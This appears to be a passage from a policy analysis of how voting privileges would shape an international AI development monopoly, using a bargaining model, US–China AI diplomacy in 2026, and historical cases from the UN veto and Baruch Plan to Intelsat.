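Gruber's objection concerns the others' outside option of 30. Suppose their position was worth 60 before the leader began its AI programme. They would then have accepted leader influence of at most 0.3, and the leader would have refused. Once the programme has cut their outside option to 30, they join, and under a workable bargain they get between 40 and 50, which is more than they would have outside but less than they had before the race. If the leader could push their outside option down to 10, they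 would accept influence as high as 0.8.

This makes the coalition of middle powers proposed by Abecassis and colleagues look more useful, up to a point. If the coalition raised its members' outside option from 30 to 45, they would accept at most 0.45 and could no longer be tempted into a captured organisation. If it raised their outside option above 50, however, they would refuse even the leader's minimum of 0.4, and the coalition would have prevented a good bargain.

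The model treats influence as a single quantity, so it doesn't show the kind of exchange that Stone describes. For example, a leader could have influence of 0.4 over nine decisions and complete control of a tenth. Its average influence would be 0.46, which is inside the workable range. But if the tenth decision settles whose orders the AI follows, that average should not reassure the other members.

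### When there are two leading powers

Without China, the organisation would leave out the second-largest national AI programme. But if China and the United States both joined, it would have to satisfy two governments that each worry about the other's influence. The researchers Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager also discuss this fear of capture by rivals.

A small change to the model can account for rivalry between the leading powers. Suppose that membership is worth 70 to both the United States and China, plus 100 times the difference between the member's own influence and its rival's, and that each would get 80 by staying out. Each will then join only if its influence exceeds the other's by at least 0.1, so no division of influence can satisfy both. Any extra privilege that makes membership more valuable to the United States makes it less valuable to China by the same amount. With equal influence,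 each would get only 70 from joining, so both would stay out.

A change in how the two governments see the danger might solve this problem, but redrawing the voting shares would not. If both came to value membership at 90, because they feared the race more, each would tolerate a rival with up to 0.1 more influence than itself. Equal or slightly unequal shares would then work. The other members would still be subject to the two leaders' combined influence. Two leaders that distrust each other might check each other and so protect everyone else, or they might privately agree to run the organisation together.

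Stone's theory suggests that two leaders would need stricter formal rules than one. When a single state dominates, the others know which state to expect to override the rules. Stone argues that once several states can manipulate an organisation, they cannot cooperate deeply unless they make it more transparent and legalistic. European integration stalled for years until its leading states accepted more formal rules in the treaties of 1986 and 1991. Ikenberry's theory implies that such rules would be harder to trust in a bargain between the United States and China, because China is not a democracy and outsiders have few ways to follow or influence its decisions. In this respect, the bargain would resemble the settlement of 1815 more than that of 1945.

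Forethought avoids the clash by leaving China off its list of nine founding members. This makes the American majority easier to agree on, since the other eight are American allies. But it does nothing to bring the Chinese programme under control, and China's government would have good reason to see the project as a hostile alliance.

### The American and Chinese positions in late 2026

In 2026 the American and Chinese governments talked about AI more than before, but publicly they were still far from any plan for joint development. After President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), he describes the countries as "two leading AI powers" that need to improve AI governance together. China's share of computing power does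 not obviously support that rank, but a government that describes itself this way is unlikely to accept a junior seat in an organisation with an American majority.

President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, and the two sides agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com, quotes the two official texts, which give the dialogue different names. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for all AI, while China's State Council called it an "AI Dialogue". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating. An incident channel places very little burden on either side, and neither has to slow its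 own work to use it.

Three days later Trump made a separate agreement with the American AI industry, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page document, which Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the companies accepted "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight boards. The text refers only vaguely to possible future "laws or regulations". Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as largely settled. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

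The accord matters to an international bargain because these companies own much of what a joint developer would have to take over. An American government that relies on them to police themselves is a long way from ordering them to stop frontier training and hand the work to an international laboratory. Outside audits could be useful later, since a joint organisation would need people who know how to inspect the companies. But under the accord the auditors would not answer to any foreign government.

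Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. They found some common ground, and BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had discussed superintelligence without defining it.

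The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a more specific account. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Both countries made the same promise, so neither gained rank by making it, which may be why they could agree. But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work. Without inspections, each government would have to take the other's word about its most secret systems.

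Trump's public position suggests he thinks the United States would do well outside the agreement and gain only modestly from joining. Basu reports that Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy, so sharing control would mean giving up something he values for its own sake. Under the model, his government would demand a great deal of influence, if it was willing to negotiate at all. Xi's calls for cooperation suggest more interest in common rules, but a country that is behind gives up little by making such calls, since rules that slowed both countries would restrain the country in front more. Xi's interest would be easier to judge if China named the inspections it would allow on its own territory.

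Advanced chips are the most concrete dispute between the United States and China. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, lists AI chips and export controls among the disagreements that remained after the November meeting. BigGo Finance reported that the United States had tightened its restrictions just before that meeting. After the May summit, the Council on Foreign Relations had observed in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* that the new trade board seemed to leave semiconductors and AI out of its negotiations.

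Export controls worsen China's position outside an agreement, much as Gruber's strong states make it worse for others to stay out. But Gruber's strong states also had an agreement that the others could join. The United States has offered China no such organisation, so for now the controls give China a reason to build its own chips. American negotiators could one day offer to relax the controls as part of a deal for Chinese membership. If they relaxed them before China had accepted firm limits, the extra chips would strengthen China's AI programme and make it easier for China to walk away. They would do better to offer chips that only a jointly controlled facility could use.

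## What the record shows about privileges and participation

If powerful states join only organisations they can influence, a joint AI monopoly will have to offer the United States privileged influence or operate without US membership. Earlier international organisations partly test whether powerful states behave this way, because their founders differed widely in how they treated the strongest states. The table sorts seven cases by whether the founders offered the United States special rights and whether it joined.

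| | The United States joined | The United States stayed out |
|---|---|---|
| Special rights offered | United Nations; Board of Peace | League of Nations; International Seabed Authority |
| No special rights offered | Chemical Weapons Convention | International Criminal Court; landmine ban |

The United States declined to join two organisations that would have given it special rights, and joined one in which it has a single vote like every other member. Influence therefore can't fully explain its decisions about which organisations to join.

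### The veto in the United Nations

The United Nations Security Council can order sanctions or military action. Five of its fifteen members have permanent seats: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. Each can veto any non-procedural decision. The jurist Richard Goldstone gives the standard explanation for these privileges, which is that China, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States "would not have joined the newly forming organization" without them.

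James (2023), in *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes*, quotes Goldstone but accepts only part of this view. The founders considered anything from two vetoes to six. Stalin would have preferred two, one American and one Soviet, while Roosevelt for a time wanted Brazil as a sixth permanent member. France at first signalled that it would not take a permanent seat, but changed its mind after American diplomats pressed it. Britain wanted France there as a counterweight to the Soviet Union in Europe and as a second colonial empire, and the United States wanted China as a counterweight in Asia. James concludes that the UN could not have existed without the American, Soviet and British vetoes.

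The scope of the veto was also open to negotiation. The leaders of all four sponsoring powers wanted a veto, but they disagreed about whether a permanent member should have to abstain when it was a party to the dispute. The Americans, British and Chinese thought it should. The Soviet government refused, and James points out that it had more to fear. The United States could expect friends on the Council to vote with it, while the Soviet Union in 1945 had none there. The League of Nations had also expelled the Soviet Union for attacking Finland, which Stalin had not forgotten. At Yalta in February 1945 the powers agreed that a permanent member that was a party to a dispute would abstain only on votes about settling it peacefully, and could still veto the use of force against itself.

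In June the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, demanded a veto even over whether the Council could discuss a dispute. An American envoy, Harry Hopkins, raised the matter with Stalin, who called it insignificant and immediately dropped the demand. The American secretary of state believed that the conference would have failed if Stalin had supported Molotov. The demand had nearly wrecked the negotiations but mattered little to the government that made it, so the founders of an AI monopoly should be careful about taking a leading member's stated minimum literally.

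The smaller countries fought the veto and lost. Australia's delegate, Herbert Evatt, was willing to accept a veto over military action, since the great powers would do the fighting. "What we object to is a veto on a talking match," he said. He also suggested requiring three vetoes to defeat a motion. Tom Connally, an American senator, replied by tearing up a copy of the draft charter in front of the delegates, to show them that defeating the veto would destroy the charter. In the final committee vote, 30 countries supported the veto, two opposed it and 15 abstained.

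Van der Merwe and Hadshar, in *Research note on the UN Charter*, take a position between Goldstone and James. They think that some veto was close to inevitable, that France's seat was highly contingent, and that the great powers might have used the veto more narrowly if the Cold War had not followed. Their note, published by Forethought, is based on 20 hours of work, and no specialist reviewed it. They argue weakly that Congress had blocked the League of Nations because the League lacked a veto, when in fact the League's rules gave every member one. President Truman's memoirs provide better evidence that some veto was close to inevitable. He wrote that the Senate would have passed no arrangement without it. Truman favoured the veto, so he was not neutral, but he knew the Senate well.

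The Soviet case suggests that the leading state with the fewest allies will need a written veto most. In an AI organisation full of American allies, the United States could often get its way by persuading a few of them. China could not do this, so it would have good reason to insist on a written veto.

The veto has hindered the UN. According to United Nations University's *The World Needs an Assembly, Not a Board, of Peace*, permanent members vetoed an average of three to four resolutions a year between 1946 and 1991, then five in 2022, seven in 2023 and eight in 2024. Other members have partly got around the veto through the General Assembly, where every country has one vote. When two permanent members blocked action over the Suez crisis in 1956, the Assembly created the UN's first armed peacekeeping force.

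### The League of Nations

The League of Nations, founded after the First World War, offered the United States a permanent seat on its Council. Decisions needed the agreement of every member present, so the United States could have blocked almost anything the League tried. The unanimity rule was partly meant to reassure the Senate, which still rejected the Treaty of Versailles.

The main objection was to Article X of the League's Covenant, in which members promised to defend one another's territory against attack. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge argued that this took away Congress's power to declare war. A veto did not address his objection, because the obligation was in the treaty itself and seemed to apply without a vote. James reports that 35 of the 49 Republican senators would have accepted the Covenant if it came with a statement that Congress could require the United States to withdraw. President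 Wilson refused. The treaty then won a majority but not the necessary two thirds.

An AI monopoly would impose a heavier obligation of the same kind. Its members would have to stop developing advanced AI at home from the first day, as they had promised, however many votes they had. A government that objected to this ban would gain little from a larger voting share. A right to leave, which is roughly what the Republicans wanted, would address the objection more directly, but it would also make the ban easier to escape.

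Having a veto in the League of Nations also did not stop powerful members from leaving. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, blocked a resolution condemning the invasion, and then left. Germany left in 1933.

### The Seabed Authority and its mining company

The International Seabed Authority is the closest of the seven to a joint developer. Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, it controls mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters, on behalf of all countries. The convention also provided for the Authority to own a mining company, the Enterprise. Member states would have paid for its first mine, and private mining companies would have had to sell it their technology. The Reagan administration refused to sign the convention, objecting to these terms and to the lack of a guaranteed American seat on the Authority's Council.

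In 1994 the other countries rewrote the terms to meet the American demands. The new agreement reserves a Council seat, if that state wants it, for the state that had the largest economy when the convention took effect in November 1994, which was the United States. The 36-member Council normally decides matters of substance by a two-thirds vote, but a majority in any of its four voting groups can block a decision. The United States would sit in a group of four, so it would need two allies there to block. Mining regulations need consensus, so the United States could block them alone.

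The 1994 agreement also removed most of what would have made the Enterprise powerful. Members no longer had to finance its first mine, companies no longer had to sell it technology, and it was to begin with joint ventures. The Authority's secretariat would do its work in the meantime. The Enterprise has never mined anything, partly because of low metal prices, which also held private companies back from the deep sea for decades.

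The Clinton administration signed the agreement in 1994, but the Senate has never voted on it. In 2012, 34 senators declared their opposition, enough to deny the treaty a two-thirds majority. Germany, Japan, France and Britain joined between 1994 and 1997. The concessions helped to bring in almost every industrial country, but not the United States, which had pushed hardest for them.

By late 2026 the United States was considering applications to mine the seabed in international waters under its own law. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reported that a Canadian firm expected a ruling by mid-December on its application to explore and mine. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) describes conservation groups'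 court challenge to an earlier step, the first certification of an exploration application under that law since Trump took office. The title of Mongabay's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* indicates that the American claims are no longer small. Meanwhile the Authority still had no mining rules. Its Council postponed them again in July, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*.

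The founders of an AI monopoly could avoid part of this outcome. The reserved Council seat did the Authority little harm, because it only takes effect if the United States joins, but the changes that weakened the Enterprise took effect even though the United States stayed out. If the founders have to weaken a joint laboratory to attract a leading member, they should make the change lapse if that member doesn't join.

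### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and provides for inspections of military sites and private factories. It has 193 members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, and none of them has a veto under the convention.

The 41-member Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons slightly favours industrial countries. Seats are divided among regions, and within the regions 16 of the 41 normally go to the states with the largest chemical industries. This makes an American seat almost certain, but the seat carries only one vote. A substantive decision needs 28 votes, so the United States would need 13 other members to block one. Stopping a surprise inspection is harder. If one member accuses another of cheating and requests an inspection, the Council can stop it only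 with 31 votes, within 12 hours. No member requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how a great power would react to one.

The United States accepted these terms for several reasons. Congress had ordered the army in 1985 to destroy most of its stockpile, so the country was giving up a weapon it no longer much wanted. The convention also restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it, and the American industry's trade association warned that staying out could cost as much as $600 million a year in sales. Finally, the convention was due to take effect on 29 April 1997 with or without the United States. If the country had not joined by then, it would have had no seat on the first Council and no American inspectors. The Senate approved the convention on 24 April by 74 votes to 26, seven more than needed.

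In the previous section's terms, the outside option was poor, and the other members had made it worse. An AI monopoly could do the same by withholding chips or AI, though this would have less effect on a country that made its own. The United States also had much less to give up in 1997 than it would have with AI.

American governments have since taken some privileges that the convention does not provide. A 1998 law allows the president to refuse an inspection on grounds of national security and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country. In 2002 the United States campaigned to remove José Bustani, the head of the convention's organisation. The members, who have equal votes, dismissed him by 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international labour tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful. These episodes fit Stone's view that a powerful state will use informal power where the rules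 give it little formal power.

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives no member a veto, so the other members have been able to act against Russia's wishes. In 2017 Russia used its veto in the Security Council to end a UN investigation into who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria. The next year the convention's members voted 82 to 24 to give their own organisation the job, over Russia's strong objections. In 2023 Russia also lost its seat on the organisation's Executive Council. It has stayed in the convention, perhaps because leaving would look like an admission that it wanted chemical weapons.

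### The Criminal Court and the landmine ban

Governments created the International Criminal Court in 1998 to try people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. The United States wanted the Security Council to control which cases went forward, which would have let any permanent member veto a prosecution. The other governments instead agreed that the Council could suspend a case for a year only by passing a resolution, which any permanent member can veto. The United States, China and Russia have not joined the court.

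Britain and France joined the International Criminal Court, although they lost the protection of their UN Security Council vetoes. France had obtained a clause that let any new member reject the Court's authority over war crimes for its first seven years. The founders of an AI monopoly might win over a reluctant government with a temporary exemption open to every member, provided it does not cover the dangerous AI work.

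The Court can pursue some cases without the three absent powers. In 2025 it took custody of Rodrigo Duterte, a former president of the Philippines, and convicted a militia leader for crimes in Darfur. The Darfur case came from the Security Council, which can send the Court cases from countries that never joined. Through the Council, the United States, Russia and China have some influence over a court that has no authority over crimes on their own territory. The Court has achieved much less when it has pursued their leaders or allies. It issued warrants for Vladimir Putin in 2023 and Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in 2024, but could arrest neither. The United States responded to the Netanyahu warrant by sanctioning the Court's staff.

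The negotiators of the 1997 landmine ban also rejected American requests for an exception covering mines in Korea, an optional nine-year delay and a right to withdraw in wartime. These exemptions would not have given the United States more say over the treaty, but they would have been privileges in practice. After the refusal, the United States did not sign. Russia and China also stayed out.

Members of the mine ban have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Those mines can no longer injure anyone, regardless of what non-members such as Russia do with theirs. But the ban proved vulnerable when a powerful non-member became a threat. After Russia invaded Ukraine and used mines on a large scale, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave the ban.

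An AI monopoly without the leading states would have the same weakness and little of the benefit, since states such as Italy are unlikely to build superintelligence anyway. The members that could build it would probably behave like Russia's neighbours once they thought an outsider was close to succeeding.

### The Board of Peace

The Board of Peace, which Trump founded in January 2026, is the most extreme recent case of privileged influence. The Security Council had approved it to oversee a ceasefire and reconstruction in Gaza until the end of 2027. The charter sent with the invitations, published in Magid's *Full text*, describes a general organisation for peace "in areas affected or threatened by conflict" and does not mention Gaza.

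The charter names Trump as chairman. He decides which states to invite, and membership lasts three years unless he renews it or the state pays more than $1 billion in the first year. He can expel a member unless two thirds of the others object. Each state has one vote, but no decision takes effect without his approval. He can also issue resolutions himself, decide finally what the charter means, and dissolve the organisation when he thinks fit. He picks his successor. Unless he resigns, he can be replaced only if an executive board, whose members he chooses and can dismiss, votes unanimously that he is incapacitated.

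This gives the chairman both blocking and directing power. These powers belong to a person rather than a country, since Trump serves separately as the American representative. A later American president would not inherit the chair unless Trump had named that president as successor, so the United States could end up in an organisation it did not control.

The Board of Peace lists 28 members on its website, including Argentina, Egypt, Hungary, Indonesia, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and Vietnam. Of the 28, only the United States is a permanent member of the Security Council. Axios' *Trump's Board of Peace debuts* (2026) named 14 countries that had not accepted by February, including Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Ukraine. China and India were noncommittal, and Russia had not decided. Trump had withdrawn Canada's invitation.

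The governments that declined gave several reasons, and the chairman's powers were not the most prominent. France's foreign minister supported the Gaza plan but said "no to creating an organization as it has been presented", because it would replace the UN. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Slovenia's prime minister also thought the mandate too broad, and that Britain's foreign secretary objected to Putin's possible membership and told the BBC that the charter was "a legal treaty that raises much broader issues". Michigan Public (2026) reported that Sweden would not sign the text as it stood and that Norway wanted further talks with the United States. Diplomats who want to stay on good terms with an American president may prefer to criticise the mandate rather than the chairman's powers, so their public reasons are an imperfect guide to their actual objections.

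The states that joined gave up very little. Contributions are voluntary, a member can leave at once by writing to the chairman, and the Board has no authority on a member's territory without that member's consent. Governments risk little by accepting a dominant chairman on those terms. They would risk much more in an AI monopoly, which would require them to give up their own advanced AI and admit inspectors.

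None of the eight countries that would found Forethought's AI project with the United States is on the Board's list. Forethought's terms are much milder, and access to advanced AI would be a stronger attraction than a seat on the Board. Still, close American allies were willing to take some diplomatic risk to stay out of an organisation that an American president controlled. In these seven cases, the largest privilege that rival great powers accepted in one another was the power to block decisions.

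The Board has achieved little so far. In its November report to the Security Council, it warned that the ceasefire could collapse and blamed both Israel and Hamas, according to Cornwell (2026), in *Trump's Board of Peace faults Israel and Hamas*. Xinhua's *Trump meets Gaza "Board of Peace" members amid stalled peace plan* (2026), citing The New York Times, reported that Israel was still bombing Gaza almost daily and that the committee appointed to govern the territory had yet to enter it. Gaza would be a hard problem for any organisation, so the failure is weak evidence about the charter.

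### Missing cases and higher stakes

Seven cases are too few for a reliable pattern, and the most informative cases may be missing. Diplomats seldom draft a treaty they know a great power will reject. If powerful states have quietly blocked many proposals for equal organisations, those proposals belong in the bottom right of the table, and leaving them out makes privileges look less necessary than they are. Weak states may also have blocked proposals that gave a powerful state too much, but nobody has counted either kind of proposal.

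The results in the table also depend on the American constitution, which requires two thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty. Presidents accepted both the League and the revised seabed terms, but neither treaty won that much support in the Senate. Britain and France joined every organisation in the table except the Board of Peace. Whether the United States joins an organisation by treaty therefore depends on the 67th most willing senator, who may care more about sovereignty or party advantage than about votes on a council. Roosevelt prepared for this by putting leading Republicans in the delegation that negotiated the UN Charter, which the Senate approved by 89 votes to 2. Giving the United States extra influence would be a poor substitute for that kind of preparation.

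None of the seven bodies held a monopoly on a technology that could make one country dominant. The United States could lose a vote on chemical inspections and remain the strongest country in the world. If it handed its most advanced AI to a joint organisation and then lost a vote on how to use it, the loss might be permanent, so it would probably ask for more privileges than it did in 1997. The other members would also risk more by granting them. Governments have seldom bargained over a joint monopoly of an important technology, and the best-documented attempts are the Baruch Plan for atomic energy and the satellite organisation Intelsat.

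## Two earlier plans for a joint monopoly: atomic energy and communications satellites

In 1946 the United States offered to hand the dangerous parts of its atomic industry to an international authority, but the Soviet Union refused the terms. In 1964 the United States and its allies founded Intelsat, which built and ran the first global network of communications satellites. The United States began with a majority of Intelsat's votes and gave it up nine years later. The planners meant each organisation to be the only one of its kind, so both resemble a joint AI monopoly more closely than the United Nations or the Chemical Weapons Convention does.

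### Owning the dangerous work

In January 1946 the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, asked a committee under Dean Acheson to work out how the world could control atomic energy. The committee enlisted five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran a public power authority. The others were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and executives from a telephone company, a chemical company and General Electric. Their plan became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

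In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) started from the obvious plan and unanimously rejected it. The plan was to let every country develop atomic energy for peaceful use, ban the bomb and send inspectors. They objected mainly that peaceful and military work shared most of their steps. A reactor built for power could also make plutonium for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge what a government meant to do with a lawful product. Every government would suspect the others, which would give it a reason to start its own secret programme.

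Inspection also looked impractical. A single plant for enriching uranium by diffusion would need about 300 inspectors. They would have to question people as well as read meters, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, worked. Barnard and colleagues expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anyone else would. They doubted that good scientists would take a job spent looking for bad faith. Inspectors who did no research would fall behind, and could hardly search for a factory that used a principle they didn't know.

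The consultants therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority. It would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, run the refineries and the plants that made bomb material, and have the sole right to study atomic explosives. Governments and companies could still use radioactive tracers, small research reactors and eventually some power stations, under licence. The Authority would still need inspectors, but their job would be easier because any uranium mine it didn't run would be illegal, whatever the miners planned to do with the ore. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) argues similarly that an AI monopoly would need less invasive monitoring than other kinds of control, though it might reduce national sovereignty.

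The plan depended on two technical beliefs. One was that nobody could produce atomic energy on a useful scale without uranium, so controlling uranium would largely control the technology. The other was that engineers could "denature" bomb material, leaving it usable in a power station but useless for weapons without a major effort to restore it. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) notes that denaturing is not technically possible. The consultants had expected about half of all atomic power to come from reactors that ran on denatured fuel, and they were willing to leave those reactors in national hands. The Authority would therefore have had to take the reactors back or let governments keep material for bombs. Barnard and colleagues expected the line between safe and dangerous work to move, which is one reason they wanted the Authority to do research. The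 managers of an AI monopoly would also have to move that line as better algorithms made smaller training runs dangerous.

In case the plan failed, the consultants also wanted the Authority to spread its plants and stockpiles among countries, so that no government would gain a large advantage by seizing those on its own territory. They said much less about who would run the Authority. They wanted an international staff and some accountability to the United Nations, but they proposed no voting rule. Acheson's committee added that the United States could keep making bombs after the Authority opened, and that its government would decide when to stop.

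### Baruch's veto and the American timetable

Bernard Baruch, a financier and the US representative on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented the American plan there on 14 June 1946. He kept the Authority but weakened it. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he left mining and refining to private industry, although the consultants had wanted the Authority to do both.

In the speech that appears in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch made his most controversial addition, a call for swift and certain penalties for any state that built a bomb, separated bomb material, seized one of the Authority's plants or obstructed its work. Any permanent member of the Security Council could have vetoed such penalties, but Baruch said that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements." He worried that a government that seized a plant might have a bomb within a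 year, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, and that the other members could not spend those months in debate.

Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto was probably worthless in practice. If a great power broke the treaty, the only real sanction would have been the threat of war. The United States could have attacked despite a Soviet veto, and a majority vote at the UN would not have forced the Soviet Union to submit. Baruch had therefore fought over a rule that would have changed little. He may have wanted to limit the American loss if the Soviet government cheated. He may also have wanted a plan with his own name on it, since he did not want to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants.

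The timetable gave the United States a more useful privilege, which Zaidi and Dafoe call a "hidden U.S. veto". The Authority would start with a survey of uranium and thorium, so the Soviet Union would have to reveal secret information about its resources at once. The United States would share its technical knowledge in stages, and would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only when the whole system of control was working and the penalties were in place. Until then, it could declare the controls inadequate and withdraw, keeping its bombs and good information about Soviet uranium supplies. The Soviet Union could also withdraw, but the United States would still have that information.

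American officials had considered a looser timetable. In December 1945 Byrnes took a plan to Moscow under which one stage could begin before the previous one was complete. That would have made it harder for either side to stall the process by insisting that an early step was unfinished.

### The Soviet refusal

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with the opposite timetable, under which the United States rather than the Soviet Union would take the first large risk. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and two UN committees would exchange information and oversee the agreement, subject to the Security Council veto. Only the United States had atomic bombs, so it would have disarmed before anyone had built a system that could detect a secret Soviet programme.

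Gromyko argued in the Security Council on 14 February 1947 that the American proposals were designed to secure an atomic monopoly for one country (UN Security Council, *Hundred and sixth meeting*, 1947). He also complained that they put off the ban on weapons indefinitely, because the ban had to wait for a complete system of control. The Americans could reasonably answer that a ban without controls would rest on trust, but that answer did not make their own promise to disarm later any more certain.

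In March Gromyko raised an objection that went well beyond punishment. *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*, a press report in Papers Past, says he predicted that the control body would contain a majority whose goodwill the Soviet Union could not count on, and which might make one-sided decisions. He refused to let such a body interfere in the Soviet economy. The Authority would own mines, choose reactor sites and decide who received fuel, so a hostile majority could have done the Soviet Union considerable harm without accusing it of anything.

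Gromyko had good evidence for that majority. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) reports that only the Soviet Union and Poland abstained in the Atomic Energy Commission's vote of 30 December. Suppose the same twelve countries had governed the Authority with one vote each. The United States side would have had ten votes, enough to meet a two-thirds rule (eight votes) or a three-quarters rule (nine). The Soviet Union and Poland could have blocked a decision only if the rules required at least eleven votes, so it is easy to see why the Soviet government held on to its veto.

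ControlAI's explanation, that countries did not want to give up sovereignty, is correct but incomplete, because the Soviet government was prepared to discuss inspection. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, a Soviet scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, warned in October 1946 that the country's position looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control, with special inspection bodies, within the Security Council system. He may have approved it mainly for show, since in August 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb.

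### Whether more privilege could have saved the atomic plan

The United States could have answered one of Gromyko's most prominent complaints by letting the Soviet Union keep its veto over punishment. If Zaidi and Dafoe are right, it would have given up very little by doing so. But the objection about the Soviet economy would have remained unless the Soviet Union also had a veto over the Authority's ordinary management.

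A veto over management would have let either great power stop the Authority from opening a mine or building a reactor, while the treaty still barred everyone else from doing so. Countries that wanted atomic power would have had to go without it or break the treaty. A veto does more harm in a body that has to build and run facilities for everyone than in one that only forbids them.

Giving the United States more privilege would have made the plan even less acceptable to Moscow, since the Americans already had a friendly majority and a favourable timetable. Earlier disarmament might have helped, but the American government had its own fears. It was rapidly bringing its soldiers home while Soviet troops remained in Europe, and OSTI's *international control*, a US Department of Energy history, describes the government's refusal to give up the bomb without adequate controls.

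The main obstacle was probably that both governments preferred to have the bomb. Gromyko, looking back forty years later in a passage that the Wilson Center quotes, had no doubt that Stalin would have insisted on building a Soviet bomb. He added that Stalin knew Truman meant to keep the American ones. This is only one official's late recollection, but the crash programme supports it. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough. They think the American administration had also lost hope by the middle of 1946 and was negotiating only for propaganda. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, so its alternative to an agreement had been a bomb of its own within about three years. Better voting rights in the Authority would have been a poor substitute for that.

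An earlier offer might have had a better chance. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and begin talks on controlling it. Stalin had not yet seen the weapon used or committed his government to a crash programme. The offer might still have failed, because the Soviet Union was already working on a bomb.

### Intelsat's first bargain

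In 1961 the United States was losing the space race, but it led in communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which recommends Intelsat as one model for an AI project, describes how, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked for ways to win the race. His advisers suggested a moon landing and a global satellite network. The network would carry telephone calls and television to developing countries, and the Americans hoped it would spread their influence there at the expense of the Soviet Union. They also wanted to forestall AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, which was planning its own network, mostly for rich countries.

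The United States could have built the network alone, since it had the satellites and the rockets. Congress had also created a private company, COMSAT, to set up the system. The president appointed three of its fifteen directors, and it raised $200 million from investors. But a network imposed by one country would have been poor propaganda, and other countries had to allow ground stations on their territory. The American government therefore looked for partners but kept the talks small. It avoided the UN, where it feared Soviet delays and expected poorer countries to demand one vote each. The European governments negotiated as a bloc, so the Americans insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology.

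The interim agreement of 1964 based votes on expected use of the system, which the founders estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, so calls between the American mainland and places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico added to the American share. The United States received 60.1% of the votes, the Europeans 31.4%, and Canada, Japan and Australia 8.5% between them. COMSAT managed the system.

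The United States could pass ordinary decisions by itself. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed its votes plus another 12.5%. For some of these, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed after 60 days. The other members held 39.9% of the votes, so opponents could block an important decision that the United States supported only if they held more than 27.4% (39.9 − 12.5). Where the lower requirement applied, they needed more than 31.4% (39.9 − 8.5).

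| Decision | Votes needed besides the American ones | Opposition needed to block the United States | Could a united Europe block it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | No opposition was large enough | No |
| Important | 12.5% | More than 27.4% | Yes, with 31.4% |
| Budgets, contracts and launches after 60 days | 8.5% | More than 31.4% | No, but only just |

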